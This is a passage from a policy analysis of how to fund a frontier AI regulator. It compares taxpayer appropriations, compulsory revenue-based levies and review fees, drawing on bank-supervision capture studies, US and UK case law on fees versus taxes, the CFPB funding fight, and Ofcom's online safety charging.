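Taxpayer funding would remove all five channels that depend on a firm's payments, but firms can also influence a regulator without paying it. *How Do AI Companies "Fine-Tune" Policy?* (Wei, Ezell and colleagues, 2024) reports interviews with 17 AI policy experts about regulatory capture. Fifteen mentioned agenda-setting, in which companies influence which problems officials take up. Thirteen mentioned advocacy, ten mentioned influence over academic research and nine mentioned companies' control of information. The interviews are evidence of what experts worry about, but they can't show how often such influence changes a decision.

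A regulator's dependence on companies for information is probably the hardest kind to escape. Even a tax-funded evaluator learns about an unreleased model mainly from the company that built it. The evaluator can run its own tests, but the company knows how it trained the model, which weaknesses its staff have already found and which tests the model is likely to pass. An evaluator without enough experts or computing power has to accept more of the company's explanations.

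Hiring also links firms to their regulators. Lim, Hagendorff and Armitage (2023) report in *Regulatory Connections and Public Subsidies* that nearly one in three US banks has a director who once worked for or advised a bank regulator. They found that these banks faced weaker discipline and shifted more risk onto the public safety net. They attribute this to bias among regulators rather than an exchange of favours.

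Agarwal and colleagues found that state examiners came closer to matching federal examiners' strictness in states where more of them later got jobs in finance, perhaps because banks hire the most capable examiners. This seems to conflict with the previous finding, but both could be right, since a former colleague on a bank's board may get a sympathetic hearing even if examiners don't soften their ratings to win jobs.

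In the same study, state examiners also appeared more lenient where the legislature controlled the banking department's funds, which might reflect lobbying by banks. The link disappeared when the researchers included their other measures in the same analysis, so it is weak evidence against appropriations. It is still consistent with the concern that firms can lobby over a regulator's budget without paying any of it.

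The choice between taxes and fees also affects how much expertise the regulator can afford. Among state bank regulators, spending on training was associated with stricter ratings, while total budget per dollar of bank assets made no clear difference. A compulsory levy that paid for skilled evaluators Congress would not fund could make the regulator less dependent on AI developers for information. The objection to industry money is much stronger when firms can leave the regulator than when they must pay regardless of what it finds.

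### Matching safeguards to channels

A formula charge is the best protection against withheld payments and private bargains, provided that it divides a budget the payers don't control. It doesn't stop a firm from leaving, so the law has to restrict that directly. The Dodd-Frank Act, for example, generally stops a bank from changing its charter while it is under a formal enforcement order or a memorandum of understanding on a serious matter, unless the regulators agree. This also prevents the bank from responding to enforcement by taking its fees away from a regulator that depends on them.

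The rule doesn't stop a bank from leaving its regulator before the regulator acts. WaMu was under no such memorandum until September 2008, so the rule would have let it leave during most of the time the OTS was finding problems. An AI law could close this gap for outside evaluators by requiring a developer to keep its IVO for a fixed term and get the government's approval before replacing it. The outgoing IVO should still deliver its report.

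Separating billing from review staff is easy, but would achieve little in an industry with five developers, because every evaluator would know without seeing an invoice that developer A paid the most. The OTS case also suggests that the separation would shield the wrong people. OTS examiners wrote up hundreds of deficiencies, but senior officials failed to act on them. Senior officials are the most likely to worry about income because they are responsible for the whole agency's budget.

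A better separation would have a board or legislature set the budget and a head evaluator make decisions about models. If the agency's director could overrule the evaluator, the director should have to record the reasons. The evaluator would still want to keep a large payer in business, because the evaluator's job would depend on the agency's income. A funding formula that protects that income would help more.

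If the regulator published its review queue, it would be much harder to move one developer's model ahead of another's without anyone noticing. The queue could list when each model arrived, its place in line and the reason for any change. Developers would object to revealing models they had not announced, so the regulator could use code numbers until release.

A queue wouldn't show whether evaluators judged A's model more gently, or whether anyone acted on their findings. For that, the regulator could publish how many serious problems each developer had left unresolved for more than, say, 90 days. It would have to withhold details that could help an attacker. A similar count for WaMu would have warned investors, who instead relied on satisfactory ratings from the OTS.

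Capping one payer's share sounds like the obvious answer to a concentrated industry, but the arithmetic is awkward. Suppose no developer may supply more than 25 percent of the illustrative regulator's $200 million:

| Developer | Ordinary bill | Bill with a 25% cap | Capped bill as share of revenue |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | $80 million | $50 million | 0.06% |
| B | $60 million | $50 million | 0.08% |
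| C | $40 million | $50 million | 0.13% |
| D | $15 million | $37.5 million | 0.25% |
| E | $5 million | $12.5 million | 0.25% |

The cap would make the smallest developers pay about four times A's rate. With five payers, a cap below 20 percent couldn't raise the whole budget. Taxpayers could cover the shortfall instead, which would be $40 million if A and B paid $50 million each and the others paid their ordinary bills.

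It isn't clear that such a cap would make a regulator much more independent. WaMu's share was well below 25 percent, and the OTS still treated it gently. A cap is also unnecessary for protecting revenue under a compulsory levy that reassigns a lost payer's share, because the formula already replaces the money. Caps are more useful for IVOs, whose clients can leave and take their fees with them.

Limits on moving between regulator and firm address a source of influence that exists however the regulator is funded. US law already bars a bank's lead examiners from taking paid work at that bank for a year after they leave the government. A similar rule for AI evaluators should cover the developers whose models they reviewed, and new recruits should not review their former employers. A ban on working for any developer would probably do more harm than good, because few people can do this work and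 many would refuse a government job that shut them out of the industry.

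## Legal limits on collecting and spending the money

Developers have fewer ways to pressure a regulator funded by a compulsory levy than one funded by fees they can withdraw, but a regulator usually can't impose a levy on its own authority. In the US and Britain, the legislature has to authorise the charge and, separately, the spending of the proceeds.

### Charging without a specific law

The Independent Offices Appropriation Act of 1952 gives US federal agencies their one general power to charge fees. It allows the head of an agency to set a fair fee for a service, considering the cost to the government, the value to the recipient and the public interest.

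The Federal Communications Commission (FCC) once tried to fund its supervision of cable television as an AI levy would, by dividing the budget among firms according to their size. It estimated the yearly cost at $1,145,400 and charged each cable system 30 cents per subscriber, which would raise almost that amount. The charge came to about 0.5 percent of a typical system's subscription revenue.

In *National Cable Television Assn., Inc. v. United States* (1974), the U.S. Supreme Court read the 1952 Act as authorising fees but not taxes, and sent the FCC back to recalculate its fees. The Court described a fee as payment for a benefit that the payer receives and the rest of society doesn't, such as permission to run a broadcast station. Much of the FCC's supervision protected the public, so the agency couldn't bill the industry for the full cost. In a companion case about power companies, the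 Court ruled out annual charges on whole industries under the Act, because a fee can be charged only to someone who has applied for a service or received a specific one.

CAISI could therefore argue for charging a developer that asked it to test a model, but it could not use the 1952 Act to bill every large developer each year. Even the fee for a requested test might be disputed, since a test for biological weapons risk mostly benefits people other than the developer. A federal appeals court partly eased this problem in 1979, when it let the Nuclear Regulatory Commission recover the full cost of licensing work even though the public also benefited.

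Money that an agency collects under the 1952 Act normally goes to the Treasury, so charging for tests under the Act wouldn't give CAISI more to spend on evaluators. Its parent, NIST, has separate authority to charge for services such as calibrating instruments. That authority might cover voluntary tests, but it wouldn't cover a levy.

The nuclear regulator needed a new law before it could charge its licence holders an annual fee. In 1986 Congress passed one that let it recover up to a third of its budget, and a federal appeals court upheld the resulting flat fee in *Florida Power & Light Company v. United States*.

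### Charges that work like taxes

The 1986 law also required the Secretary of Transportation to recover the cost of two pipeline safety programmes from the pipeline operators they covered. The Secretary set the charge at $23.99 a mile for gas pipelines and $6.41 a mile for hazardous liquid pipelines. Mid-America Pipeline paid its bill of $53,023.52 under protest and sued, arguing that the charge was a tax and that Congress couldn't let an official set a tax without much stricter instructions than usual.

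In *Skinner v. Mid-America Pipeline Co.* (1989), the U.S. Supreme Court unanimously held that Congress may let an agency set a charge, even one that is really a tax, if Congress clearly states that it is doing so and gives the agency the same kind of guidance that any other delegated power requires. The pipeline law gave ample guidance. It named the companies that had to pay, restricted the money to pipeline safety, allowed the Secretary to base the charge only on miles, volume carried over distance, or revenue, and capped the total at 105 percent of what Congress appropriated for the programmes.

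An AI law could follow this closely by defining a large frontier developer, listing the permitted bases and tying the total to an approved budget. The regulator could then settle the details. The Transportation Department chose mileage after consulting the main trade associations, though about a third of those who later commented objected. It also exempted the smallest operators because billing them would have cost more than they owed.

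A more recent case concerned whether Congress must set a numeric limit on what an agency can collect. Telecommunications companies pay into a fund that subsidises phone and internet service for schools, rural areas and poor households. Every quarter the FCC divides the fund's projected costs by the companies' projected revenue and charges each company the resulting percentage, which was 25.2 percent in early 2022. A revenue-based AI levy would use the same formula. The statute sets no maximum rate or amount and requires only that contributions be "sufficient" to support the programmes.

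In *Federal Communications Commission v. Consumers' Research* (2025), the U.S. Supreme Court voted six to three to uphold the FCC's charge on telecommunications carriers, which funds subsidies for phone and internet service. The law requires "sufficient" funding for the subsidies. The Court held that this word sets a ceiling as well as a floor, because the law also describes whom the subsidies should help and which kinds of service they can cover. Requiring a numerical limit would have cast doubt on many other charges, including the OCC's assessments on banks. It would also have achieved little, since Congress could have met the requirement by allowing the FCC to collect up to $5 trillion.

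A federal AI levy "sufficient" to pay for evaluations would probably survive under this ruling if the statute also defined the models and risks that the regulator must examine. If Congress instead told the regulator to collect whatever it takes to make AI safe, the levy would be much easier to challenge. The three dissenters wanted Congress to set a tax rate, or perhaps a cap, so a careful drafter might include a cap anyway, such as 0.2 percent of covered revenue.

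The ruling also bears on proposals for an industry-funded standards body. The justices allowed a private company to calculate the telecommunications charge because the FCC appoints the company's board, approves its budget and can change its figures before they take effect. In 1936, by contrast, the Supreme Court struck down a law that let some coal producers make rules for the rest of the industry. A body like the one Hassabis proposes could work out each developer's share, but a government agency should make the final decision so that a developer can't object that its competitors set its bill.

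### Spending outside the annual budget

The Constitution's Appropriations Clause forbids payments from the Treasury unless Congress has passed an appropriation. Its main purpose, according to the Congressional Research Service, is to constrain the executive branch officials who pay out public money. The pipeline law let the Secretary collect fees every year but spend them only as appropriations acts allowed. The FDA's drug fees similarly depend on appropriations acts.

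Congress can instead give permission once and leave it in place, as it did for the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau (CFPB), created after the 2008 financial crisis. Each year the bureau may draw whatever its director considers reasonably necessary from the Federal Reserve, the US central bank, up to a limit. The original limit was 12 percent of the Federal Reserve's 2009 operating expenses, adjusted for inflation, or about $734 million in fiscal 2022.

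Payday lenders' trade associations challenged one of the bureau's rules, partly on the ground that Congress had never properly appropriated the bureau's funding, and an appeals court agreed. The U.S. Supreme Court reversed that decision by seven votes to two in *Consumer Financial Protection Bureau v. Community Financial Services Association of America* (2024). It held that an appropriation is a law that identifies a source of public money and authorises spending it for designated purposes. The law doesn't have to expire each year or fix the exact sum. The first Congress had let the customs service and the post office pay their costs from what they collected, with no time limit, and the Constitution limits the length of an appropriation only for armies.

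Congress could let an AI regulator spend its levy on evaluations indefinitely. The Obernolte–Trahan draft would let CAISI spend its fees on them for three years.

The lenders' associations warned that if the bureau won, Congress could free every civilian agency from yearly budgets. That is a reasonable political objection, and legislators may want to keep their yearly check on an AI regulator, but the ruling leaves that choice to them.

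### The consumer bureau after its victory

President Trump made Russell Vought acting director of the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau on 7 February 2025. The next day, Vought requested no money from the Federal Reserve, saying the bureau could operate on its reserves. In July, Congress lowered the bureau's funding limit from 12 percent of the Federal Reserve's 2009 expenses to 6.5 percent, a cut of 46 percent. At 2022 prices, the maximum would fall from $734 million to about $398 million.

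By November the reserves were gone. The law describes the money that the Federal Reserve can transfer as "combined earnings", and Vought then relied on a Justice Department memo that interpreted "earnings" as profits. The Federal Reserve had raised interest rates to fight inflation, and from late 2022 its regional banks' expenses exceeded their income. Under that interpretation it had nothing to transfer, so Vought asked Congress for the money.

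A judge in Washington rejected the memo's reasoning on 30 December and held that an existing order to keep the bureau running required Vought to request funds. According to Bloomberg Law's *Trump's CFPB Must Continue Requesting Fed Funds, Court Rules* (2026), Vought asked for $145 million to last through March. That month, the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California called the use of the memo a "transparent attempt" to close the bureau (*Order Granting Motion for Summary Judgment*, 2026). The ruling permanently barred the bureau from relying on the memo, according to Goodwin's *Court Rejects DOJ Office of Legal Counsel Funding Theory* (2026).

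Some lawyers still think the memo was right. Consumer Finance Monitor's *Why Judge Jackson Is Wrong* (2026) argues that treating all revenue as earnings creates a needless constitutional problem. But the bureau and the Federal Reserve had always read "earnings" as all revenue, and another part of the Federal Reserve's legislation uses "net earnings" to mean what remains after expenses. The memo's reading would also have had the odd result that the bureau lost its income whenever the Federal Reserve raised interest rates far enough.

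In September 2026, a third judge found Trump's attempt to halt funding for the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau (CFPB) unlawful and unconstitutional, according to *Another judge rejects Trump's attempt to halt CFPB funding* (Berry, 2026). A group of states had sued in Oregon in December 2025 (Oregon Department of Justice, *Defunding the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau*). *State of New York v. Vought* (Farrell and Mustafa, 2026) lists that case as still open in October 2026.

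None of these rulings restored the old limit. All 11 Democrats on the Senate Banking Committee backed a bill to restore it and lock in the funding (Berry 2026, *Senate Dems introduce bill to fully restore CFPB funding*). Vought told a House panel in July that the bureau shouldn't "exist in its current form" and asked for further limits on its money and powers (Law360, *'Bind Our Agency'*). His term as acting director was due to end three weeks later (Williams 2026, *CFPB's Vought testifies for the first time before leaving*). The president's nominee for permanent director said he had an "open mind" about staff numbers and might reconsider plans to cut hundreds of jobs (Law360, *Trump CFPB Pick Says He Has 'Open Mind' On Staffing Levels*).

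Standing funding kept the bureau's money flowing without a vote when Congress failed to act, but a majority could still cut it. The July 2025 act passed the Senate by 51 votes to 50 under a special budget procedure, while an ordinary spending bill usually needs 60 votes to get past a filibuster. If the illustrative regulator had a $200 million ceiling and Congress cut it by the same proportion, the new maximum would be $108 million, below the regulator's $160 million of fixed costs.

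The CFPB's funding law also could not protect the bureau from its own director. The Supreme Court had ruled in 2020 that the president must be able to remove the director freely. If an AI law let a director collect whatever was necessary, a president who opposed the regulator could appoint someone who decided that no money was necessary. The law should instead require the director to bill developers for the full approved budget. It should also base those bills on a measure less open to dispute than "earnings", the kind of word that has already caused trouble for both the CFPB and the EU's profit-capped platform fee.

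### California's two-thirds rule

A state levy must comply with the state's own constitution. The difference between a fee and a tax is especially important under California's, because a new or higher tax needs two-thirds of each house (54 votes in the Assembly and 27 in the Senate), while a fee needs only a majority (41 and 21).

In 1978, California voters passed Proposition 13, which requires a two-thirds vote of the legislature to raise state taxes. Legislators could still pass broad regulatory fees by majority vote, and in 1997 the state's Supreme Court upheld one that made paint companies and other businesses help pay for treating children exposed to lead. Voters limited the use of such fees in 2010 with Proposition 26, which treats every compulsory state charge as a tax unless it falls under one of the listed exceptions.

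The exception most useful for AI covers the reasonable cost of issuing licences and permits, carrying out investigations, inspections and audits, and enforcing the related rules. A charge for certifying IVOs under SB 813 would easily qualify, and a levy to inspect developers and investigate incidents probably would too. General research into AI risks, or a public computing centre, would be much harder to justify as a regulatory cost.

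The state would also have to prove that each developer's share bears a fair or reasonable relationship to the burden the developer places on the regulator or the benefit the developer receives. A revenue-based levy might fail this test. The illustrative regulator reviews four models from A and four from E, but charges A $80 million and E $5 million. California could argue that A's models reach many more people and so need closer supervision. A could reply that its four reviews take no more work than E's. Because the outcome is uncertain, sponsors with two-thirds support would be wise to pass the levy as a tax. Sponsors with only a bare majority should limit it to clearly regulatory costs and keep records of what each developer causes the state to spend.

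New York has no two-thirds rule for taxes, so its legislature had less reason to worry about whether the charge would be called a tax. But under the state's constitution, a law that delegates the taxing power must specify the type of tax and provide for review. A developer might argue that the RAISE Act fails this test because it doesn't explain its "pro rata shares". The state's best reply is that the charge isn't a tax, because it only recovers the cost of regulating the companies that pay it.

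### Federal preemption of a state levy

Congress can override a state tax or fee. The Internet Tax Freedom Act of 1998, for example, bars states from taxing internet access, though its definition of a tax excludes fees for a specific privilege or service. A presidential order, such as the one directing agencies to challenge state AI laws, can't override a state statute as Congress can.

The proposed ten-year ban on state AI regulation that the House passed in May 2025 would have allowed a state fee only if it was reasonable, based on cost and applied equally to comparable systems that don't use AI. New York's levy would not have met these conditions because it applies only to AI developers. The Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove the ban from the bill, which also cut the consumer bureau's funding.

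Newer proposals would probably affect a levy even without mentioning one. If the FRONTIER Act or the Obernolte–Trahan draft overrode New York's duties for developers, the levy would have almost nothing left to pay for, and a court might treat the levy itself as one of the overridden duties. If Congress overrode only some of the duties, New York could keep charging for the rest, but its office would be smaller and developers would pay less.

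The draft would preempt New York's law for three years. During that time, the state would have to either pay its evaluators from general taxes or dismiss them and hire a new team later. A state could instead pass a general tax on large technology companies and use the proceeds to fund AI oversight. Federal limits on state safety rules would be less likely to block such a tax, but the oversight office would have to compete with schools and hospitals for the money.

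### British charges and taxes

British governments have needed Parliament's consent to raise money since the Bill of Rights of 1689, and courts have applied this rule even to small charges. After the First World War, the official in charge of food supplies let a dairy company buy milk on condition that it paid a charge of twopence a gallon. The courts held in *Attorney-General v Wilts United Dairies* that the charge was unlawful without clear authority from Parliament, even though the company had agreed to it. In 1991 the House of Lords stopped a London council from charging £25 for informal planning advice because no statute allowed the fee.

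The AI Security Institute could not make developers pay to release a model unless Parliament passed a law. It has a stronger legal case for charging a company that voluntarily buys a test, since government departments can make contracts, but it would still need the Treasury's approval to keep the income.

Under the Treasury's handbook *Managing Public Money*, a public body should normally set a charge to recover the full cost of a service, including overheads, and no more. The illustrative regulator could thus charge its average cost of $10 million a review. A charge begins to look like a tax when it exceeds the cost of the service or has no clear link to what the payer receives. According to the handbook, charging some customers more in order to charge others less also normally turns the charge into a tax, even if the total only covers costs.

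By that standard, a levy based on revenue would probably count as a tax, because A would pay 16 times as much as E for the same number of reviews. Parliament can still authorise one, as it did when it let Ofcom base its online safety fees on worldwide revenue. The bill would need a separate vote in the House of Commons, called a ways and means resolution, to approve the charge. Tax receipts normally go into the Consolidated Fund, the government's general account, so the bill or the Treasury would also have to let the regulator keep the money.

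## Combining the sources and coping with growth

A law can give an AI regulator several sources of income, as Congress did for the FDA and the Nuclear Regulatory Commission. If taxpayers, the industry and individual developers each fund part of the work, losing one source does less damage. But someone has to decide which payer funds which task, and the combined sources have to support the regulator both before it sends its first invoices and after its costs have multiplied.

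### Matching tasks to payers

Australia's general policy, described in the Department of Finance's *What is the Australian Government Charging Framework?*, is that identifiable people or groups who create a specific demand for a government activity should pay for it, unless the government has decided to fund it. The department's *What is the Australian Government Charging Policy?* lists activities that charges may not suit, including policy development, law enforcement and national security.

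The example regulator could divide its $200 million this way. Suppose developers request 15 of its 20 reviews and it starts the other five itself, for example after an accident.

| Task | Yearly cost | Payer |
|---|---|---|
| Standards and research | $20 million | Taxpayers |
| Continuing supervision, including the five reviews that the regulator starts | $150 million | All five developers, through a levy on revenue |
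| The 15 reviews that developers request | $30 million | The developer that asks |

It makes sense for taxpayers to fund standards and research because no particular firm creates the demand for them. A good test for biological risk helps the public, foreign governments and small developers that owe no levy. Tax funding also keeps the largest developers from paying the people who write their rules. The strongest objection is that a failed budget vote would stop this work, which everything else depends on. Evaluators funded by the levy would keep testing models, but against standards that nobody was updating. The law could let the levy fund standards at the previous year's level until an appropriation arrived. That would bring in industry money, but only temporarily and through a formula that no firm controls.

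A levy suits supervision because most of the cost of supervision stays the same however many models developers submit. Developers can object that they would be paying for a service they can't refuse, from a supplier that decides how much of it to provide. This is the most serious problem with cost recovery, so a levy needs outside limits on the regulator's spending.

A developer that requests a review decides when to ask and how many models to submit, so it is fair to charge it the $2 million that each review adds to costs. The FDA's split follows similar reasoning, with about 80 percent from annual charges and 20 percent from applications. The best argument against the fee is that testing whether a model can help build a weapon is arguably national security work, which is on Australia's own list. A fee is reasonable when the law requires a review before release. While testing remains voluntary,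 as it is at CAISI, taxpayers should probably pay, because a fee would discourage requests.

If each developer requests three reviews, the bills change as follows:

| Developer | Levy | Review fees | Total | Bill under a levy alone |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | $60 million | $6 million | $66 million | $80 million |
| B | $45 million | $6 million | $51 million | $60 million |
| C | $30 million | $6 million | $36 million | $40 million |
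| D | $11.3 million | $6 million | $17.3 million | $15 million |
| E | $3.8 million | $6 million | $9.8 million | $5 million |

A's share of the regulator's income falls from 40 to 33 percent, which makes the regulator a little less dependent on A, but E's bill almost doubles. The regulator could waive the fee for a small developer's first review each year, which would cost $2 million.

Fines should not fund the regulator, so that it gains nothing by finding a violation. Britain's Ofcom passes the penalties it collects to the government. These came to £47.1 million in 2025–26, according to Ofcom's *Section 400 Licence Fees and Penalties Accounts* (2026).

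### Hiring before the first bill

A regulator can't bill anyone until it has hired staff and they have prepared its rules and worked out who owes what. This can take years. Ofcom began preparing to regulate online safety in 2020, and by July 2023, when Parliament was still debating the Online Safety Act, it had recruited 346 people for the work, according to Civil Service World's *New online safety regime will cost £169m, Ofcom says*. It had spent about £56 million by that spring. The National Audit Office's *Preparedness for online safety regulation* (2023) gave Ofcom's estimate that the total would reach £169 million by March 2025.

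Ofcom paid for its online safety work with radio licence fees. Mobile phone companies, broadcasters and taxi firms pay it for the right to use radio frequencies, and it normally hands most of the money to the government. A 2017 law lets it keep some of this money for work that it can't charge for. Ofcom's *Retention of Amounts* explains that it does so under principles that the Treasury and the responsible minister agreed to. In 2025–26 the fees covered £87.4 million of online safety costs, according to Ofcom's annual accounts. In effect, taxpayers lent Ofcom this money, because the government would otherwise have received it.

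Ofcom sent its first invoices under the Online Safety Act in October 2026, three years after the Act became law. It first had to define which revenue counts, and a minister had to set the threshold for paying. The Act also barred any fee until a statement of charging principles was in force, and Ofcom published the final version in March 2026 (*Statement of Charging Principles*, 2025). Ofcom also couldn't calculate the rate until it had every firm's revenue. More than 40 companies reported theirs, and Ofcom had to send some of them formal demands for missing information, according to its *Online safety fees* (2025). An AI regulator would have fewer companies to check.

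The online services must repay the loan. A schedule to the Act, *Recovery of OFCOM's initial costs*, requires Ofcom to charge them additional fees over three to five consecutive years, starting no earlier than the second charging year. The fees must add up to the licence money that Ofcom kept, without interest, and according to Ofcom's *Legal framework*, the money goes back to the government's general account. A firm owes the additional fee only in years when it owes the ordinary one. If Ofcom cannot collect some of the money, it bills the remaining payers for it the next year, unless the minister reduces the amount or ends the process.

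These additional fees could be large. If the £169 million estimate was right, the 2025–26 costs bring the total to roughly £256 million. Recovering that over three years would require £85 million a year, nearly doubling the industry's bill at the 2025–26 level of spending. Over five years, it would require about £51 million a year.

Kendall (2025), the technology secretary, told Ofcom in the letter *Implementation of the Online Safety Act* that the government charges the industry because companies earning revenue from online services should cover the cost of regulating them. That principle is fair, but the repayment doesn't follow it exactly. A company that grows past the threshold in 2028 will help pay for work that Ofcom did in 2021, while one that has left the market will pay nothing.

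Such changes matter more when there are only five payers. Suppose the illustrative regulator spends $200 million preparing and recovers it through the levy over four years. This adds $50 million to each year's levy and raises A's annual bill from $80 million to $100 million. If A closes before the repayments begin, the other four also have to cover its $20 million a year.

CAISI has no income from radio licences, so Congress would have to appropriate the start-up money. The law could then require developers to repay the Treasury. The repayment period should probably be at least five years, because a large extra charge in the first bills would give developers another reason to challenge the levy while the regulator is still new.

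### Reserves

A regulator that has begun billing can still run out of money if a large payer refuses to pay. Suppose A withholds its $80 million while it sues, so the illustrative regulator collects $120 million against costs of $200 million. A reserve of six months' costs, or $100 million, would cover the year's shortfall without layoffs and leave $20 million.

A reserve lasts for its size divided by the annual shortfall, which here is 100/80, or one and a quarter years. A lawsuit can last longer. Meta and TikTok sued over their European platform fees in early 2024, and the court ruled about 19 months later. The law should therefore require a developer to pay first and sue for a refund, as the American pipeline operator did when it challenged its safety charge. The reserve would then be needed only if a developer refused to pay or couldn't.

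Developers would have to fill the reserve. Adding $20 million a year to the levy would fill the $100 million reserve in five years and raise every bill by a tenth. Developer A would supply $40 million of the total, so it would fund much of the regulator's protection against a lawsuit from A itself. The FDA manages with a smaller reserve of 10 to 14 weeks' spending, but it has hundreds of payers.

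Ofcom keeps even less, with £14.8 million in cash at the end of March 2026. That was enough for a little over three weeks at its recent rate of spending, and it has limited powers to borrow. It can manage because it adds any shortfall to later bills and returns any surplus through lower ones. Ofcom's total online safety fees must meet its yearly costs without exceeding them. An AI regulator under the same rule might be unable to build a reserve unless the law counted payments into it as a cost.

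A large reserve also attracts people with other uses for the money, most obviously legislators. By most estimates, Congress withheld about $1 billion in fees from the US patent office over two decades. The Federal Communications Commission has repeatedly listed New York among the states that spend charges for 911 emergency calls on other things, and New York's AI office will depend on a levy. Payers may press for a rebate whenever the balance looks high. A hostile director can also drain a reserve, as Russell Vought did at the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau.

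A separate account for the reserve is useful but may not be enough. In 2011 Congress created a reserve fund for surplus patent fees. Only the patent office may spend the money, but Congress must first release it. An AI law could grant standing permission to spend the reserve and limit withdrawals to named events, such as a payer's default or a lapse in appropriations. The director should still have to bill for the full budget, however much is in the account.

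Another useful rule would return any diverted or surplus money to the developers in proportion to what they had paid. A legislature that wanted to take the reserve would first have to repeal the refund, and five large companies would have a strong reason to object. A later legislature could still repeal this rule, as it could any ordinary law, but taking the reserve would be harder to hide in a long budget bill.

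### Five years of rapid growth

A reserve can cover a shortfall in one bad year, but not a shortfall that grows every year. Suppose the illustrative regulator's costs grow by 30 percent a year because developers release more models and each takes longer to test. For comparison, Ofcom's online safety budget grew by about 20 percent a year between 2022–23 and 2025–26, from £41.6 million to £72.6 million.

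The table compares three ways to fund the whole regulator. An appropriation starts at $200 million and grows by 3 percent a year. A cost-recovery levy collects whatever the regulator needs. A fixed levy takes 0.1 percent of covered revenue, which starts at $200 billion and grows by 50 percent a year.

| Year | Cost | Appropriation | Covered revenue | Cost-recovery rate | Income from fixed levy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
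| 1 | $200 million | $200 million | $200 billion | 0.100% | $200 million |
| 2 | $260 million | $206 million | $300 billion | 0.087% | $300 million |
| 3 | $338 million | $212 million | $450 billion | 0.075% | $450 million |
| 4 | $439 million | $219 million | $675 billion | 0.065% | $675 million |
| 5 | $571 million | $225 million | $1,013 billion | 0.056% | $1,013 million |

By the fifth year, the appropriation covers only 39 percent of the cost. The cost-recovery levy covers all of it while taking a smaller share of developers' revenue each year, because revenue grows faster than costs. The fixed levy collects about $1 billion that year, 77 percent more than the regulator needs. Its surplus totals $829 million over five years, which would tempt the regulator to find uses for it and the legislature to take it.

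These results depend on assumptions that could easily fail. They assume the regulator can hire enough qualified people, which the FDA couldn't do even when it had the money. The table also assumes that Congress never votes for a large increase. The administration's request for CAISI would more than double the agency's budget in one year, so a determined Congress could keep pace for a while. Finally, the results assume that revenue rises along with the work.

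Suppose revenue falls by 20 percent a year instead, while costs still grow by 30 percent. This could happen if developers cut their prices to compete and people used the models more. Revenue would also fall if investors and customers lost interest, but the models already in use would remain as dangerous as before.

In the fifth year, covered revenue is $82 billion. The fixed levy raises $82 million, or 14 percent of what the regulator needs. A cost-recovery levy still raises the full $571 million, but its rate reaches 0.70 percent, seven times the original. If A's share of revenue stays at 40 percent, it owes $228 million on sales of about $33 billion. Developers would probably survive a charge that size, but they would fight it harder than in a boom.

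A cap would protect the firms that pay the levy at the regulator's expense. A cap of 0.2 percent of revenue would first limit the levy in the third year, when it could raise only $256 million of the $338 million needed. By the fifth year the gap would be $407 million. The law should specify in advance who fills the gap, because Congress might otherwise have to find the money during an industry slump. A standing appropriation that pays only the amount above the cap would do this, and taxpayers would owe nothing while revenue was growing.

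A levy based on old revenue figures would also strain firms whose sales have since fallen. Ofcom bases its fees for 2026–27 on revenue from 2024. Under a similar rule, an AI developer whose sales had collapsed since 2024 would still owe a share based on that year's revenue. The regulator could let such a firm pay in instalments, and use the reserve to cover the delay.

### Who controls the regulator's spending?

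Cost recovery keeps pace with growth because the regulator can pass its costs on, but that also gives it less reason to economise. If the illustrative regulator spent another $20 million on new staff, taxpayers would pay nothing and A would owe another $8 million. Some of that hiring might be unnecessary, but the developers would call it unnecessary even if it were needed.

Most regulators need someone else's approval for their spending. In a 2021 survey of regulators of industries such as energy and telecommunications, the Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD) found that 91 percent submit their costs to the legislature or a budget authority for approval (*Equipping Agile and Autonomous Regulators*). Of those funded by fees, 43 percent set the fee themselves and another 45 percent propose it to the government or legislature. Approval of the total matters more than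 approval of the fee, because once the total is fixed, a cost-recovery formula leaves the regulator little freedom over the rate.

Budget approval also restores some of the political control that a levy is supposed to reduce. The OECD notes that most budget appropriations are annual and that multi-year funding can protect a regulator from politically motivated changes. A legislature could do the same for a levy by approving annual ceilings three years at a time. In the example above, the ceilings would be $200 million, $260 million and $338 million. If the workload grew more slowly than expected, the regulator would have to bill less than the ceiling.

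Ofcom's record under a government spending cap suggests that fee funding doesn't have to produce runaway budgets. The budget for its older duties rose by a total of 3 percent between 2022–23 and 2025–26, less than inflation, and most of Ofcom's budget growth came from new duties. But the cap doesn't show whether the older work received enough money, because a regulator can keep its costs down by doing less.

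Australia applies more of its controls when an agency wants to introduce or change a charge. The minister needs Cabinet approval and must approve a "cost recovery implementation statement", according to the Australian Department of Finance's *Information Sheet for Ministers* (2020). If the charge carries a high risk, the finance minister must also agree before the agency publishes the statement. The statement gives payers information on how the charge works and how the activity is performing. The Australian Department of Infrastructure's *Cost Recovery Implementation Statement* for its classification work, for example, defines regulatory charges as recovering some or all of an activity's "minimum efficient costs".

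That standard would protect developers from paying for waste, but it would be hard to apply to frontier AI because few other bodies do the same work. The regulator could publish what it spends on each type of review, and an auditor could compare those figures with outside evaluators' prices. The lowest price should not automatically become the standard, since an evaluator can save money by trying less hard to find dangerous abilities.

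Australian departments must also review their charges at least every five years (Australian Government, 2017). This is too slow for an AI regulator, whose costs would be 3.7 times as high after five years if they grew 30 percent a year. The departments also carry out the reviews themselves, so payers may doubt that anyone has looked hard for savings.

Under British law, Ofcom must publish each year how much it has received in online safety fees, how much it still expects to collect and what the work cost, according to its *Legal framework*. But if a company disputes its revenue or fee, Ofcom decides the amount. An AI law should let an independent tribunal decide such disputes, provided the developer pays the fee while waiting for the decision.

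Outside auditors can examine the regulator's spending. The National Audit Office, which audits public spending for Parliament, reported on Ofcom's preparations three years before the first invoice. GAO could do the same for an American AI regulator every two years, reviewing its costs, staffing and delays but not its findings about particular models. Developers could give the auditors evidence of waste without gaining a say in what the regulator tests.

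The auditors should also look for charges that are too low. Australia's agriculture department charges exporters for inspections and other regulation, but the government has added A$138.4 million to that income since 2023–24, according to the department's *Export Cost Recovery Implementation Statement 2026–27 documents now published* (2026). The department began new charging arrangements in July 2026 and will not return to full cost recovery until 2029–30. An AI regulator whose charges fell that far behind its costs would need similar help from the general budget, and would have to test fewer models if the legislature refused.
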